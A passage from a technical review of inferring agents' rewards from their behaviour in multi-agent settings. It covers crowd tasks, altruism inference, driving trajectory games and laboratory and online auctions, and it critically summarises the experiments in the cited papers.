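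One task in the experiments, Left-Right, meets this condition. Agents choose a side and receive a penalty equal to the share of the crowd on that side. If a share x goes left, the average penalty is x² + (1 − x)², which is lowest at one half. Self-interested agents also split evenly, since anyone on the busier side would rather switch.

In Invest, by contrast, the two concepts predict opposite behavior. Each firm has a product quality from 0 to 9. At each step, it earns 0.03 for each point of its own quality, loses 0.2 for each point of the average quality, and pays 0.2 if it invests. A firm with quality 0 gains 4.5 points on average from investing while the market's average quality is low, so it recovers the cost within two steps. But if all firms gain a point, each earns 0.03 more and loses 0.2 more per step, so a central controller would never invest. If firms are observed investing, a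 population-level method must therefore infer that higher quality benefits them all.

### Results for the crowd

Chen and colleagues gave both methods demonstrations from 100 agents. The demonstrators played a Nash equilibrium in Invest, Malware and a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors. In Malware, agents pay to remove an infection whose cost depends on how infected the others are. The demonstrators followed a social optimum in Left-Right and in Virus, where agents choose between going out and social distancing.

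The researchers evaluated each inferred reward by comparing the social optimum under it with the social optimum under the true reward. They did this even for the Nash tasks, because social optima are more likely to be unique. They do not report the error in the rewards themselves. The table gives results, averaged over 10 runs, after the researchers changed the rules of movement. Policy deviation is the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) between the two policies. The last two columns show how far the average return falls short of the true optimum's.

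| Task | Demonstrations | Policy deviation, individual | Policy deviation, population | Lost return, individual | Lost return, population |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | Nash | 0.305 | 1.130 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Malware | Nash | 0.411 | 1.466 | 0.46 | 1.10 |
| Rock-Paper-Scissors | Nash | 7.089 | 7.550 | 0.70 | 1.06 |
| Virus | Social optimum | 1.544 | 1.892 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Left-Right | Social optimum | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

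Individual-level inference loses less return in all three Nash tasks, and population-level inference loses slightly less in both social-optimum tasks. This is what we would expect if assuming the right solution concept helps. With the original rules of movement, Chen and colleagues likewise found larger errors for the population-level method in the Nash tasks and good results for both methods in the social-optimum tasks.

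The size of the task could explain part of the pattern. The large differences in policy deviation are in Invest and Malware, which have ten states each. The other three tasks have two or three states, and the difference is small in all of them, including Rock-Paper-Scissors, where the population-level assumption is wrong. Also, one run with 100 agents gives individual-level inference 100 examples but population-level inference only one averaged record.

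The demonstrations do not easily explain the good result in Invest. The loss from average quality is the same whatever a single firm does, so it cancels out of the individual-level objective. The social optimum depends on this term, because without it a central controller would want firms to invest. The demonstrations therefore gave no evidence about the part of the reward that the test depends on most. The reported optimum is also doubtful. By the printed reward formula, never investing would return about −30.2, which is better than the −35.05 given for the true optimum.

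As in the single-agent reduction, a zero reward maximizes the exact objective, so individual-level inference also needs a tie-breaking rule. Chen and colleagues prove that the true reward is among the solutions when there is enough data, but not that it is the only one. Their practical algorithm replaces the best response with a logit response at precision 1, which changes the objective. If agents always choose an action whose advantage is d in a one-step problem, the exact objective is 0 for every d ≥ 0, while the smoothed one is

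d − d · eᵈ / (1 + eᵈ) = d / (1 + eᵈ).

This is highest at d ≈ 1.28, whatever the true advantage is. The smoothing excludes the zero reward but also sets the scale of the inferred reward.

A second experiment comes closer to changing only the agents' goals. Two groups of 64 agents fight on a grid and earn points for attacking and killing opponents. Each agent maximizes its own reward in one version and its group's average reward in the other. The population-level method deviated more from the demonstrators when agents maximized their own rewards, which supports the explanation based on the solution concept. Chen and colleagues show these results only as curves, and trained the demonstrators with a learning algorithm that doesn't guarantee an equilibrium.

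### Altruism as a rival explanation

The weight w in the Prisoner's Dilemma suggests another approach, which is to infer the agents' concern for one another together with their rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that agent i in a group of n maximizes

Rᵢ(s, a) = rᵢ(s, aᵢ) + wᵢ/(n − 1) · Σ r_k(s, a_k),

where the sum runs over the other agents. The intrinsic reward rᵢ is what the agent wants for itself, and wᵢ is its altruism. If every wᵢ is −1, the game is zero-sum. If every wᵢ is n − 1, all agents have the same reward, so a common goal appears as strong altruism.

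In this model, an agent's own action doesn't directly affect the others' intrinsic rewards, so altruism can influence behavior only through the states that follow. The model can represent the Prisoner's Dilemma if the joint action leads to one of four outcome states and the players' rewards depend on that state.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing an agent in two different groups can separate its altruism from its intrinsic reward. In a simplified example, helping a partner lowers the agent's own reward by d and raises the partner's by g. If the agent gives weight w to the partner's gain and responds noisily at precision 1, its log odds of helping are wg − d. Suppose it helps a partner who gains 4 in 73% of cases. The log odds are then 1, so 4w − d = 1. This fits an altruistic agent with w = 1 and d = 3, but also a selfish one that enjoys helping, with w = 0 and d = −1. If the agent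 also helps a second partner, who gains only 2, half of the time, then 2w − d = 0. Only w = 0.5 and d = 1 satisfy both equations.

In the example, the partners' gains are known. In the actual problem, the researcher has to infer them from the partners' own behavior, so the proof requires every agent to appear in two groups. Adding one agent is enough, since three agents can form three pairs, with each agent in two of them. The groups must also lead to sufficiently different behavior. If these conditions hold and the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium with known precision, the demonstrations determine each wᵢ exactly and each intrinsic reward up to a constant.

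The proof also relies on the agents having the same precision. A wrong precision rescales the inferred rewards, so assuming twice a partner's true precision would roughly halve that partner's inferred gains and double the helper's inferred altruism.

### Separating altruism from reward in simulations

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested three Bayesian inferrers. The direct one computes how probable the demonstrations are in a quantal response equilibrium. The other two first estimate the policies and then prefer rewards under which those policies are nearly stable. One of them measures stability by the largest gain from deviating, as regret does but with a bonus for random choice. The other uses the policy stability gap,

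max Σ KL(πᵢ(· | s) ‖ σᵢ(· | s)),

where σᵢ is agent i's logit response to the others' estimated policies, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum runs over states and the maximum is over agents. Villin and Dimitrakakis present this as a way to avoid a behavioral model. It does tolerate departures from equilibrium, but the gap is 0 exactly when the agents are in a quantal response equilibrium, so the solution concept still guides the inference.

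In the main test, four simulated agents played random games in groups of three, with 512 states and five actions. Their altruism ranged from −5 to 5. Each inference method received 200 trajectories, either all from one group or split across all four groups. The researchers adapted MAMQL and MA-AIRL, the two noisy-best-response methods from the previous section, to the altruism model and gave them the true precision. The table shows average errors over 10 seeds. Random guessing gives an altruism error of 1, and the paper reports the intrinsic-reward errors multiplied by 1,000.

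| Inferrer | Groups | Altruism error | Intrinsic-reward error (×10³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy stability gap | 4 | 0.024 | 0.065 |
| Direct | 4 | 0.040 | 0.091 |
| Gain from deviating | 4 | 0.392 | 0.338 |
| Direct | 1 | 0.059 | 0.120 |
| Policy stability gap | 1 | 0.352 | 0.474 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.855 | 1.526 |
| Gain from deviating | 1 | 1.431 | 1.003 |
| MA-AIRL | 1 | 3.313 | 1.555 |

All three Bayesian inferrers do better with more groups, even though each group then contributes fewer trajectories. But with one group, the altruism error ranges from 0.059 to 3.313 among methods that all assume some form of noisy best response. The direct inferrer does better with one group than the inferrer based on gains from deviating does with four. The direct inferrer's priors may resolve much of the ambiguity that the theory predicts for a single group. It was less reliable in a second set of games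 with four players, where its results got worse as the number of trajectories grew.

The other experiment uses a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs work at a time. One chef gets a point for delivering food, another for cooking, and the third for both. All three are selfish or slightly hostile, with altruism between −0.25 and 0. After inferring the intrinsic rewards from 1,000 trajectories, Villin and Dimitrakakis replaced one chef with an AI partner whose altruism they could set from −8 to 8. They compared it with a partner that knew the true rewards. The last column of the table shows the error in the remaining chef's performance.

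| Inferrer | Pairs observed | Altruism error | Intrinsic-reward error | Policy error | Chef's value error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy stability gap | 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| Policy stability gap | 1 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Cloning | 1 | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With the same inference method and number of trajectories, showing the inferrer all three pairs instead of one reduces the error in the chef's value from 0.330 to 0.025. This is the paper's clearest evidence for varying the groups. With MAMQL's rewards, making the AI partner more altruistic did not help the chef and sometimes made things worse. An altruistic AI can get in the way if it is wrong about what its partner wants.

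The demonstrations in both experiments came from simulated agents that fit the model: they all had the same precision and knew one another's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis did not fit a purely selfish or a centralized model to the same data, so the experiments don't show whether one could have told from the behavior that either assumption was wrong.

They also assume that an agent's altruism is the same toward every partner. If the agent in the earlier example likes one partner more than the other, the two equations have three unknowns: the cost of helping, d, and a separate weight for each partner. An agent with d = 0 and weights of 0.25 and 0 would help exactly as often as the agent with d = 1 and a weight of 0.5 toward both.

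## Driving and other trajectory games: which kind of Nash equilibrium

Researchers who infer the goals of drivers and robots from their movements usually express those goals as a cost to minimize, which is a reward with the sign reversed. Most assume a Nash equilibrium. But trajectory games have two kinds of Nash equilibrium, and the same recorded trajectory can imply different costs under each.

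### Committing to a plan or reacting to the state

In an open-loop equilibrium, each agent sees only the starting state and commits to a complete sequence of controls, such as the steering and acceleration at every time step. Write uᵢ for agent i's sequence and Jᵢ for its total cost. The condition is

Jᵢ(uᵢ, u₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(u′ᵢ, u₋ᵢ)

for every alternative sequence u′ᵢ. If agent i deviates, the others carry on with their plans.

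In a feedback equilibrium, each agent uses a rule to choose its controls based on the current state. If agent i deviates, the state changes, and so do the others' later controls. The rules must form an equilibrium from every state at every time, including states that never occur. The Markov-game policies in the earlier sections are of this kind.

Without random disturbances, an observer can't easily tell the two kinds of equilibrium apart, because everything goes as the agents expected. The equilibria differ in what an agent thinks would happen if it did something else.

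*Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) notes that most work on such games looks for open-loop equilibria, which are easier to compute. In games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, finding an open-loop equilibrium requires solving one optimization problem per agent, while finding a feedback equilibrium requires solving a nested series of equilibrium problems, one for each time step (*Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games*, 2026). The review *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) describes open-loop solutions as suitable for short interactions in which nobody needs to replan.

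### One merge, two cost functions

Suppose car A wants to merge in front of car B, but the gap is 5 meters too short. A can speed up and B can slow down. There are two time steps, in which A adds a₁ and a₂ meters to the gap and B adds b₁ and b₂. The shortfall x therefore changes according to

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − aₜ − bₜ.

A's cost is

a₁² + a₂² + r x₂² + q x₃²,

and B's has the same form. The weight q says how much the drivers dislike a short gap at the end, and r how much they dislike one midway. In the recording, each driver adds 1 meter in each step, so the shortfall goes from 5 to 3 to 1. The researcher wants to infer q and r.

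The last step gives the same answer under both concepts, because nobody can react afterwards. A's cost is lowest when a₂ = q x₃. Since a₂ and x₃ are both 1, q = 1.

In the first step, the concepts disagree. With open-loop plans, an extra meter from A reduces both later shortfalls by a full meter, so

a₁ = r x₂ + q x₃, which gives 1 = 3r + 1 and r = 0.

With feedback, each driver closes a third of whatever shortfall is left at the second step. A's remaining cost, apart from the midway term, is therefore (x₂/3)² + (x₂/3)² = 2x₂²/9. The best first move satisfies

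a₁ = (r + 2/9) x₂, which gives 1 = 3(r + 2/9) and r = 1/9.

A driver who expects the other to react has a reason to hold back, since the other will make up part of the difference. The recorded drivers don't hold back, so if we assume a feedback equilibrium, we infer that they also mind the short gap midway. If we assume an open-loop equilibrium, we infer that they care only about the end.

Both explanations reproduce the recording exactly, and both predict the same path from any other starting gap. Their predictions differ if a truck that keeps a constant speed replaces car B. Car A then faces a single-agent problem, in which open-loop and feedback planning coincide. The open-loop weights predict shortfalls of 3.33 and 1.67 meters, and the feedback weights predict 3.10 and 1.55 meters.

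### Inferring costs from feedback play

Li, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Inference for Feedback Dynamic Games from Noisy Partial State Observations*, compared the two assumptions on simulated cars. In their main test, a leading car wants to bring a following car into a target lane. The leader's cost is

θ₁ · (own lateral position)² + θ₂ · (follower's distance from the target lane)² + effort²,

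with true weights θ₁ = 0 and θ₂ = 8. The follower wants to stay laterally close to the leader and keep a speed of 1, with a weight of 4 on each.

The demonstration is a feedback equilibrium over 40 time steps. Li and colleagues made ten noisy copies of it at each of ten Gaussian noise levels, from 0.004 to 0.04. In one version, the inference methods received noisy measurements of the full state at every time step. In the other, they received no speeds and no data from steps 11 to 19, as if something had blocked the view.

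The new method searches for costs whose feedback equilibrium comes closest to the measurements. In each round, it solves an approximate version of the game and then adjusts the estimated starting state and the weights. The baseline, by several of the same researchers, instead requires the fitted trajectory to satisfy the conditions for an open-loop equilibrium.

Li and colleagues measured error in three ways, as the distance from the noisy data, from the true trajectory, and from the true trajectories at randomly chosen new starting positions. The errors grew with the noise, but the feedback method had lower errors than the baseline on the true trajectory and on the new starts. It also did better in a game with a third car that the follower has to avoid. They show the results only as curves, without error values in the text, and do not report how far the inferred weights were from the true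 ones. Their description of the inferred costs as more accurate refers to the accuracy of the trajectories those costs produce.

Two features of the test favor the feedback method. According to the printed costs, the leader's only goal is to influence the follower, which is impossible in an open-loop equilibrium because the follower has already committed to its path. The leader also starts in the target lane, at lateral position 0, driving straight ahead. With any non-negative weights, an open-loop leader would therefore keep going straight, whereas a feedback leader can gain by steering past the lane to pull the follower over faster. The open-loop method cannot explain such a move, so the large gap between the methods may not carry over to ordinary traffic, where drivers mostly care about their own position.

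The other feature is that Li and colleagues score the inferred costs in a feedback solver, whichever method inferred them. In the merge example, the open-loop weights predict the recorded path perfectly if the researcher also plans with open-loop equilibria, but in a feedback solver they give shortfalls of 3.46 and 1.15 meters instead of the recorded 3 and 1. Scoring this way fairly tests whether the costs are useful for predicting drivers who react, but it penalizes the baseline for a change of solution concept between inference and prediction.

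The experiment shows that assuming open-loop play can give worse results when agents react. It did not test the reverse error of assuming that agents react when the demonstrations come from open-loop play.

### The right kind of equilibrium is not enough

Li and colleagues also prove that different cost functions can produce identical feedback trajectories from every starting state. In their example, two players push the same quantity toward zero over two moves, and player 2's cost function penalizes effort twice as heavily as player 1's. The quantity follows the same path whether the two players' weights on the remaining distance are 1 and 1 or 1/2 and 2.

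In the last move, player 1 closes 40% of the distance and player 2 closes 20% under the first pair of weights, and the shares are reversed under the second. A researcher could tell the two cases apart by measuring each player's effort, but not by observing only the state, as in Li and colleagues' problem. Li and colleagues suggest penalizing large weights to reduce the ambiguity. *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* (2026) gives a related example for shared steering control. Restricting the form of the costs left fewer candidates, but inference under the correct feedback concept could still return the wrong costs.

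### Inferring who goes first

A trajectory game can also have several equilibria of the same kind. When two agents' paths cross, there can be one equilibrium for each order of crossing, much like the two pure equilibria in Chicken. *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* (Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for a robot to infer which equilibrium the people around it are playing.

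The robot must already know everyone's costs, goals and rules of movement, and it observes their positions without error. It starts a solver from many random guesses about how the agents will move. From each guess, the solver finds a nearby local equilibrium, in which no agent gains by deviating slightly. After every observation, the robot gives more weight to the equilibria that predicted the new positions well. It then plays its own part in the most probable equilibrium.

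With two agents, the solver found two types of equilibria, one for each order of passing, and the agent that went first had a slightly lower cost. With three agents, it found eight types, one for each of the six possible orders and two in which all the agents circle either clockwise or counterclockwise.

In 100 simulations with three agents, inferring the equilibrium gave clearly better predictions than picking one at random. The gain came in the middle of the 10-second forecast, when the agents resolve the conflict. Both methods did well at the beginning and end because the current positions and the goals were known. When the robot also acted on its inference, costs fell for all the agents, and the same happened with five agents. Peters and colleagues show these gains only as plots. The costs include a penalty for getting too close, but the paper doesn't count collisions separately.

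The simulated people followed equilibria of the same game that the robot was solving, so the tests do not show how well the method would predict real people. Choosing at random is also a weak baseline for a robot that has watched the others move.

Because the costs are fixed, the method attributes every regularity to equilibrium selection. If people always pass on the right, it infers that they are playing the equilibrium in which everyone does so. A method that inferred costs while assuming one particular equilibrium might instead infer that they prefer the right-hand side. Peters and colleagues acknowledge that people may have such cultural preferences and see it as an advantage that the robot can adapt without modeling those preferences. This adaptation helps the robot move safely but does not identify what the people want.

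### Inferring who leads

Another possibility is a Stackelberg game, in which one agent, the leader, commits first and takes the follower's best response into account. Some researchers assign the roles by hand. In *Hardware-in-the-Loop Evaluation of Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (2026), for instance, a binary setting specifies whether the controller's car leads.

The choice of leader affects the inferred costs. At the last step of the merge, the gap is still 3 meters too short, and q = 1 for both drivers. If A leads, A adds 0.6 meters and B adds 1.2, which leaves a shortfall of 1.2 meters. A researcher who assumed Nash equilibrium would infer weights of 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 for A and 1.2/1.2 = 1 for B. A would seem to care half as much as B about the gap, although both care equally.

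Khan and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Leadership Inference for Multi-Agent Interactions*, estimate the probability that each of two agents is the leader, and let it change over time. Their method simulates what would happen next if each agent were the leader and compares the results with the observed movement. The researcher must know both agents' cost functions and observe their controls, although the state measurements can be noisy. The method can't distinguish between the two explanations of the merge because it takes the weights as given.

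In the main test, a "shepherd" wants to bring a "sheep" to a barn, and the sheep wants to reach the shepherd. The shepherd was the true leader in all 100 simulations. The method first picked the sheep as leader, then identified the shepherd with high probability between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, and was completely uncertain after 4.5 seconds. Khan and Fridovich-Keil attribute the early mistake to the method's short simulations, which look only 1.5 seconds ahead and show little effect of leadership. The method becomes uncertain later because both agents are near the barn and noise hides their intentions.

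They also simulated one car overtaking another and two cars merging. In the overtaking, the probability of leading shifted to the overtaking car as it passed. In the merge, the car that started ahead and merged first was the likely leader. Both results match right-of-way expectations, but the trajectories had no true leader to check them against, and a rule that the car in front leads would give much the same answers. They did not measure whether knowing the leader improves predictions or prevents collisions. The method is also too slow to run in a moving car. In the merge, each of its 100 simulated hypotheses took about a second to update, while new observations arrived every 0.05 seconds.

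### Real drivers at intersections

Most studies of real traffic assume a type of game and then test behavior within it, as *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026) points out, rather than identify the type of game from the data. Khakpour, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Heterogeneous Driver Interactions at Urban Intersections*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They used video-based recordings of 819 vehicles at four intersections in Washington, D.C., and fitted three versions of one model:

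- In the Nash version, drivers play an approximate feedback equilibrium.
- In the independent version, each driver plans against fixed predictions of the others.
- In the cooperative version, the drivers minimize the sum of their costs, which is centralized control.

All three use the same cost terms, rules of movement and solver, and Khakpour and colleagues calibrated each one separately. For the fit, they gave every vehicle its own ten parameters and gave the model the place and time at which the vehicle's recording ended. For the predictions, they gave the model only the starting state and the route, and used the average parameters of similar vehicles from other recordings for each vehicle. The table shows the mean position errors in meters.

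| Version | Fit | Prediction, all 819 | With another vehicle nearby (521) | No vehicle nearby (298) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1.00 | 7.45 | 7.62 | 7.16 |
| Independent | 1.03 | 7.78 | 8.09 | 7.23 |
| Cooperative | 1.05 | 7.77 | 8.04 | 7.31 |

The three versions fit almost equally well, presumably because ten adjustable parameters per vehicle can make up for a wrong solution concept. The Nash version predicts about 4% more accurately than the others, and most of its advantage comes from vehicles that had someone to interact with, as one would expect if the solution concept caused the difference. In a separate test on 96 vehicles, where the models were also given the end location, the three versions did not differ significantly, and the cooperative one had the lowest average error.

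The model includes a delay in how drivers perceive one another. Khakpour and colleagues switched it off for the Nash predictions because average delays did not transfer to new drivers. Leaving it on would have raised the Nash error on the 96 vehicles from 7.42 to 7.66 meters. They say the three versions differ only in how the drivers' plans are linked, but they don't state whether they also switched off the delay in the other two.

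The study also tests an older inverse reinforcement learning model that assumes the other cars move at constant speed. Its prediction error is 8.38 meters, 0.93 more than the Nash version's. The independent version also plans against fixed predictions, but its error is only 0.33 meters more than the Nash version's. Most of the older model's extra error therefore probably comes from its other features, such as using one reward for all drivers.

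Khakpour and colleagues did not test an open-loop Nash version. The independent version is not a substitute, because it predicts the other drivers' behavior as if they ignored everyone else, whereas open-loop agents plan against one another's actual plans.

The recordings also could not identify the weight on avoiding crossing traffic for 71% of the vehicles checked, because real drivers rarely came close enough for it to matter. Khakpour and colleagues then simulated 93 much tighter encounters, of which 43% ended in a collision with this weight at 100 and 12% with it at 1,000. Raising it to 1,000 and also setting the steering weight by hand reduced the prediction error from 7.45 to 7.29 meters, about half the reduction from assuming Nash rather than independent planning.

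## Human bidders whose true values are known

Nobody knows the true costs of the drivers at the Washington intersections, so Khakpour and colleagues could only check how well the inferred costs predicted movements. In a laboratory auction, the experimenter assigns each participant a value for a fictitious item and pays the winner that value minus the price. A researcher can then hide the values, infer them from the bids and compare the two. Because the bidders are human, they may not have followed the solution concept used in the inference, whichever one it is. The assigned value may also not be the whole reward, since the experimenter controls only the money and a participant may enjoy winning.

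### From a bid to a value

One example is a first-price auction with three bidders, whose values are spread evenly between $0 and $30. Each bidder knows their own value but only the distribution of the others'. In a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, the version of Nash equilibrium for games with private information, no bidder can raise their expected payoff by changing only their own bidding rule. In this auction's equilibrium, everyone bids two thirds of their value, so the bids are spread evenly between $0 and $20.

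A bid of b beats both rivals with probability P(b) = (b/20)². As in the simulated auctions, the best bid satisfies v = b + P(b)/P′(b). The last term is b/2, so v = 1.5b, and a bid of $16 implies a value of $24.

Now suppose the bidders are risk-averse and will accept a smaller profit for a better chance of winning. A common model gives a profit of x the utility x^θ, where θ = 1 means no risk aversion and a lower θ means more. A bidder then maximizes P(b)(v − b)^θ, which leads to

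v = b + θ P(b)/P′(b).

With θ = 0.5, everyone bids 80% of their value, so a bidder with a value of $24 bids $19.20. Inferring the value from this bid with the correct θ recovers the $24, while assuming risk neutrality gives 1.5 · $19.20 = $28.80. Both inferences use the same equilibrium concept, so the 20% error comes entirely from the assumed utility function.

More competition makes this error smaller. With six bidders, P(b)/P′(b) is only b/5, and the risk-neutral inferrer overestimates the values by 9%.

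### The same bids under four models

Bajari and Hortaçsu (2003), in *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, tested several inferrers on bids from an experiment by Dyer, Kagel and Levin. In that experiment, 18 business students in three groups of six drew random values between $0 and $30. For each value, a student wrote down one bid in case there were three bidders and another in case there were six. A coin toss then determined the number of bidders. Bajari and Hortaçsu dropped the first four of 28 rounds and compared five inferrers based on four models:

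- The risk-neutral equilibrium inferrer uses the first formula above, with P estimated from all the bids. A second version estimates a separate bid distribution for each student.
- The risk-averse equilibrium inferrer adds θ and also lets the students' bid distributions differ.
- The learning inferrer assumes that students choose the best bid against the bids they have seen so far, which the experimenters wrote on a blackboard.
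- The noisy-best-response inferrer applies the logit formula to expected profits. It assumes that values are spread evenly between two unknown limits and estimates those limits and the precision.

Bajari and Hortaçsu compared each inferred distribution of values with the true one. For every dollar amount, they calculated the difference between the true and inferred shares of values below it. The table gives the average and largest differences.

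| Inferrer | 3 bidders, average | 3 bidders, largest | 6 bidders, average | 6 bidders, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, identical bidders | 0.107 | 0.180 | 0.039 | 0.051 |
| Risk-neutral, different bidders | 0.031 | 0.054 | 0.053 | 0.082 |
| Risk-averse | 0.016 | 0.095 | 0.018 | 0.067 |
| Learning | 0.132 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.078 |
| Noisy best response | 0.118 | – | 0.105 | – |

The risk-averse inferrer has the lowest average error for both group sizes, and noisy best response has the highest with six bidders. Bajari and Hortaçsu conclude that rational models give better estimates than behavioral ones. But average errors vary almost as much among the three equilibrium inferrers as across the whole table. With three bidders, the equilibrium inferrers' errors range from 0.016 to 0.107, and noisy best response is only slightly worse at 0.118. With six, the learning inferrer has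 a lower average error than one of the equilibrium inferrers. The choice between risk neutrality and risk aversion, or between identical and different bidders, therefore matters about as much as the solution concept.

The measure also compares distributions rather than individual values, so overestimates for some bidders can offset underestimates for others. With the separate bid distributions, the inferred values of one unusually aggressive student were more than 20% too high. Bajari and Hortaçsu suggest that some students may get a thrill from winning. If so, part of this student's apparent error is a correct inference about a reward that the experimenter did not assign.

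### Why risk aversion did well and noise did badly

The risk-averse inferrer was supposed to estimate each student's θ by comparing students at the same point in their bid distributions, such as the median. Since all students drew values from the same distribution, differences between their median bids should reflect differences in risk aversion. But in two of the three groups, most estimates of θ were negative, which would imply that the students valued the item at less than they bid. Bajari and Hortaçsu therefore set θ to 0.5 for everyone, a typical figure from experiments where the values were known.

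The two group sizes offer another way to estimate θ, because each student made both bids with the same value. In the example above, the bidder with θ = 0.5 bids $19.20 against two rivals and $21.82 against five. Setting the two inferred values equal gives

19.20 + 9.60θ = 21.82 + 4.36θ,

so θ = 0.5 and the value is $24. The real students were less consistent. In Bajari and Hortaçsu's regressions, they bid on average about 81% of their value with three bidders and 87% with six. If bids were exactly proportional to values, the same calculation would give a θ of about 0.25 and values about 9% too low. The model with θ fixed at 0.5 thus gave good estimates even though one fixed degree of risk aversion does not describe how these students bid.

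The noisy-best-response inferrer placed the values between $2.31 and $38.12 in the three-bidder data and between $8.44 and $31.21 in the six-bidder data. The true limits were $0 and $30 in both. Bajari and Hortaçsu trace the problem to bids that have little chance of winning. In equilibrium, a $10 bid beats five rivals only about 1% of the time. All low bids are therefore worth almost nothing to a student with a low value, and the logit formula predicts a nearly random choice among them. But the real students in this situation bid close to their values and never above them.

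Part of the failure may come from the estimation rather than the solution concept. Bajari and Hortaçsu explain that payoffs and noise can be separated only if the distribution of values stays the same across group sizes, yet they report a different distribution for each size. They also tried combining noise with risk aversion. This combination had worked well for Goeree, Holt and Palfrey in an experiment where the values were known, but it fit extremely poorly when the values had to be inferred as well.

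The 2003 working paper favors the risk-neutral model with different bidders because it doesn't require assuming a value for θ. The abstract of the journal version, Bajari and Hortaçsu (2005), instead singles out the risk-averse model as giving reasonable estimates.

### A later test with unequal bidders

Chernomaz and Yoshimoto (2014), in *Are Estimates of Asymmetric First-Price Auction Models Credible?*, repeated the exercise on bids from an experiment at Ohio State University. In each round, three students first bid against one another. Two of them then became partners, sharing the higher of their two values, and the third faced a single bid from the partners. The third student's value stayed the same, so the difference between that student's two bids provides evidence about risk aversion, as in the calculation with three and six bidders.

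The risk-neutral model again overestimated the values, and allowing for risk aversion made the estimates clearly more accurate. With the more flexible risk-averse models, a statistical test could not distinguish the inferred distributions from the true ones, but the samples were small, so this is only moderate evidence that they match. Chernomaz and Yoshimoto left out the learning and noisy models because researchers seldom use them on real auctions. Their results support the earlier finding about risk aversion but don't compare solution concepts.

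### Inference from low regret

In online ad auctions, advertisers bid against one another thousands of times and keep adjusting their bids, so they may never settle into an equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, assume only that each advertiser ends up with low regret. An advertiser's regret is how much more it could have gained per auction, on average, by always making the one bid that was best in hindsight, with its rivals' recorded bids unchanged. Many simple learning algorithms achieve low regret without any knowledge of the rivals.

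Let ΔP(b′) be the average change in clicks if the advertiser had always bid b′, and ΔC(b′) the average change in its payments. A value per click of v is consistent with a regret of at most ε if

v · ΔP(b′) − ΔC(b′) ≤ ε for every bid b′.

Suppose a higher bid would have brought 0.09 more clicks per auction and cost 2.70 more, while a lower bid would have lost 0.09 clicks and saved 1.80. If the bidder has no regret, a click must be worth at most 2.70/0.09 = 30 and at least 1.80/0.09 = 20. If we allow a regret of 0.09, the range widens to 19 to 31. The researcher can get a single estimate by picking the value that gives the lowest regret.

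Low regret corresponds to a solution concept called coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint distribution π of actions from which no agent gains by switching to one fixed action in advance:

Σ π(a) · [Uᵢ(a) − Uᵢ(a′ᵢ, a₋ᵢ)] ≥ 0

for every agent i and action a′ᵢ, where Uᵢ is agent i's payoff and the sum runs over all joint actions a. If π(a) is the share of rounds in which the agents played a, the left side is the average amount that agent i would have lost by always playing a′ᵢ. Therefore, if every agent's regret is at most ε, the record of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium to within ε.

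A correlated equilibrium has to satisfy a stricter condition than a coarse correlated equilibrium. Adding up its inequalities over all the actions recommended to an agent gives the coarse condition, but the coarse condition doesn't imply each of those inequalities. For example, a bidder might gain by switching to 25 in just the rounds where it bids 20. This rules out a correlated equilibrium but not a coarse one, because bidding 25 in every round might be worse.

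With only two actions, the two conditions are the same. For example, in the Chicken data where drivers take turns, both allow any crash payoff c up to −1. But picking the lowest regret narrows the range to c ≤ −2, because the drivers then do better than either fixed action by the widest margin. This tie-breaking rule goes beyond the assumption that regret is low.

Nekipelov and colleagues applied their method to ad auctions at Microsoft and found that advertisers commonly bid as much as 40% below their inferred values. The researchers did not know the advertisers' true values, so they could not check this figure.

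### An ad auction with known values

Nisan and Noti had already run an experiment that made such a check possible. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (Nisan and Noti, 2016) describes 24 sessions in which five participants competed for five ad positions. The positions received clicks with probabilities from 2% to 38%, and a click was worth 21, 27, 33, 39 or 45 coins, depending on the participant. Each session had 1,500 auctions, one per second, and participants could change their bids at any time.

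Half the sessions used the generalized second-price (GSP) rule from the simulated auctions, and the other half used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) rule, where each winner pays for the loss its presence causes the others. Under VCG, bidding one's true value is always optimal, but participants kept changing their bids until the end, and changed them more often as the session went on.

Nisan and Noti inferred the values from the second half of each session. For VCG, the equilibrium method takes a participant's average bid as the value. For GSP, they tried two equilibrium methods, one assuming that each auction is in the equilibrium that produces VCG prices, and the other assuming that a participant's average bid is a best response to the distribution of the others' bids. In both auction types, the regret method picks the value with the lowest regret.

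Under VCG, the average bid and the regret method had almost the same root mean squared error, at 23.4% of the true value. Under GSP, the regret method's error was 25.5%, compared with 28.9% for the best-response method and 30.6% for the method based on VCG prices. Only its advantage over the VCG-price method was statistically significant. That advantage is surprisingly small, given that the bids in just 13.3% of the GSP auctions satisfied the VCG-price method's equilibrium conditions without adjustment.

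None of these errors is small. A researcher who ignored the GSP bids and guessed the average value, 33 coins, for every participant would have an error of 30.7%, the same as the VCG-price method, but would need to know that average.

### High values and low values

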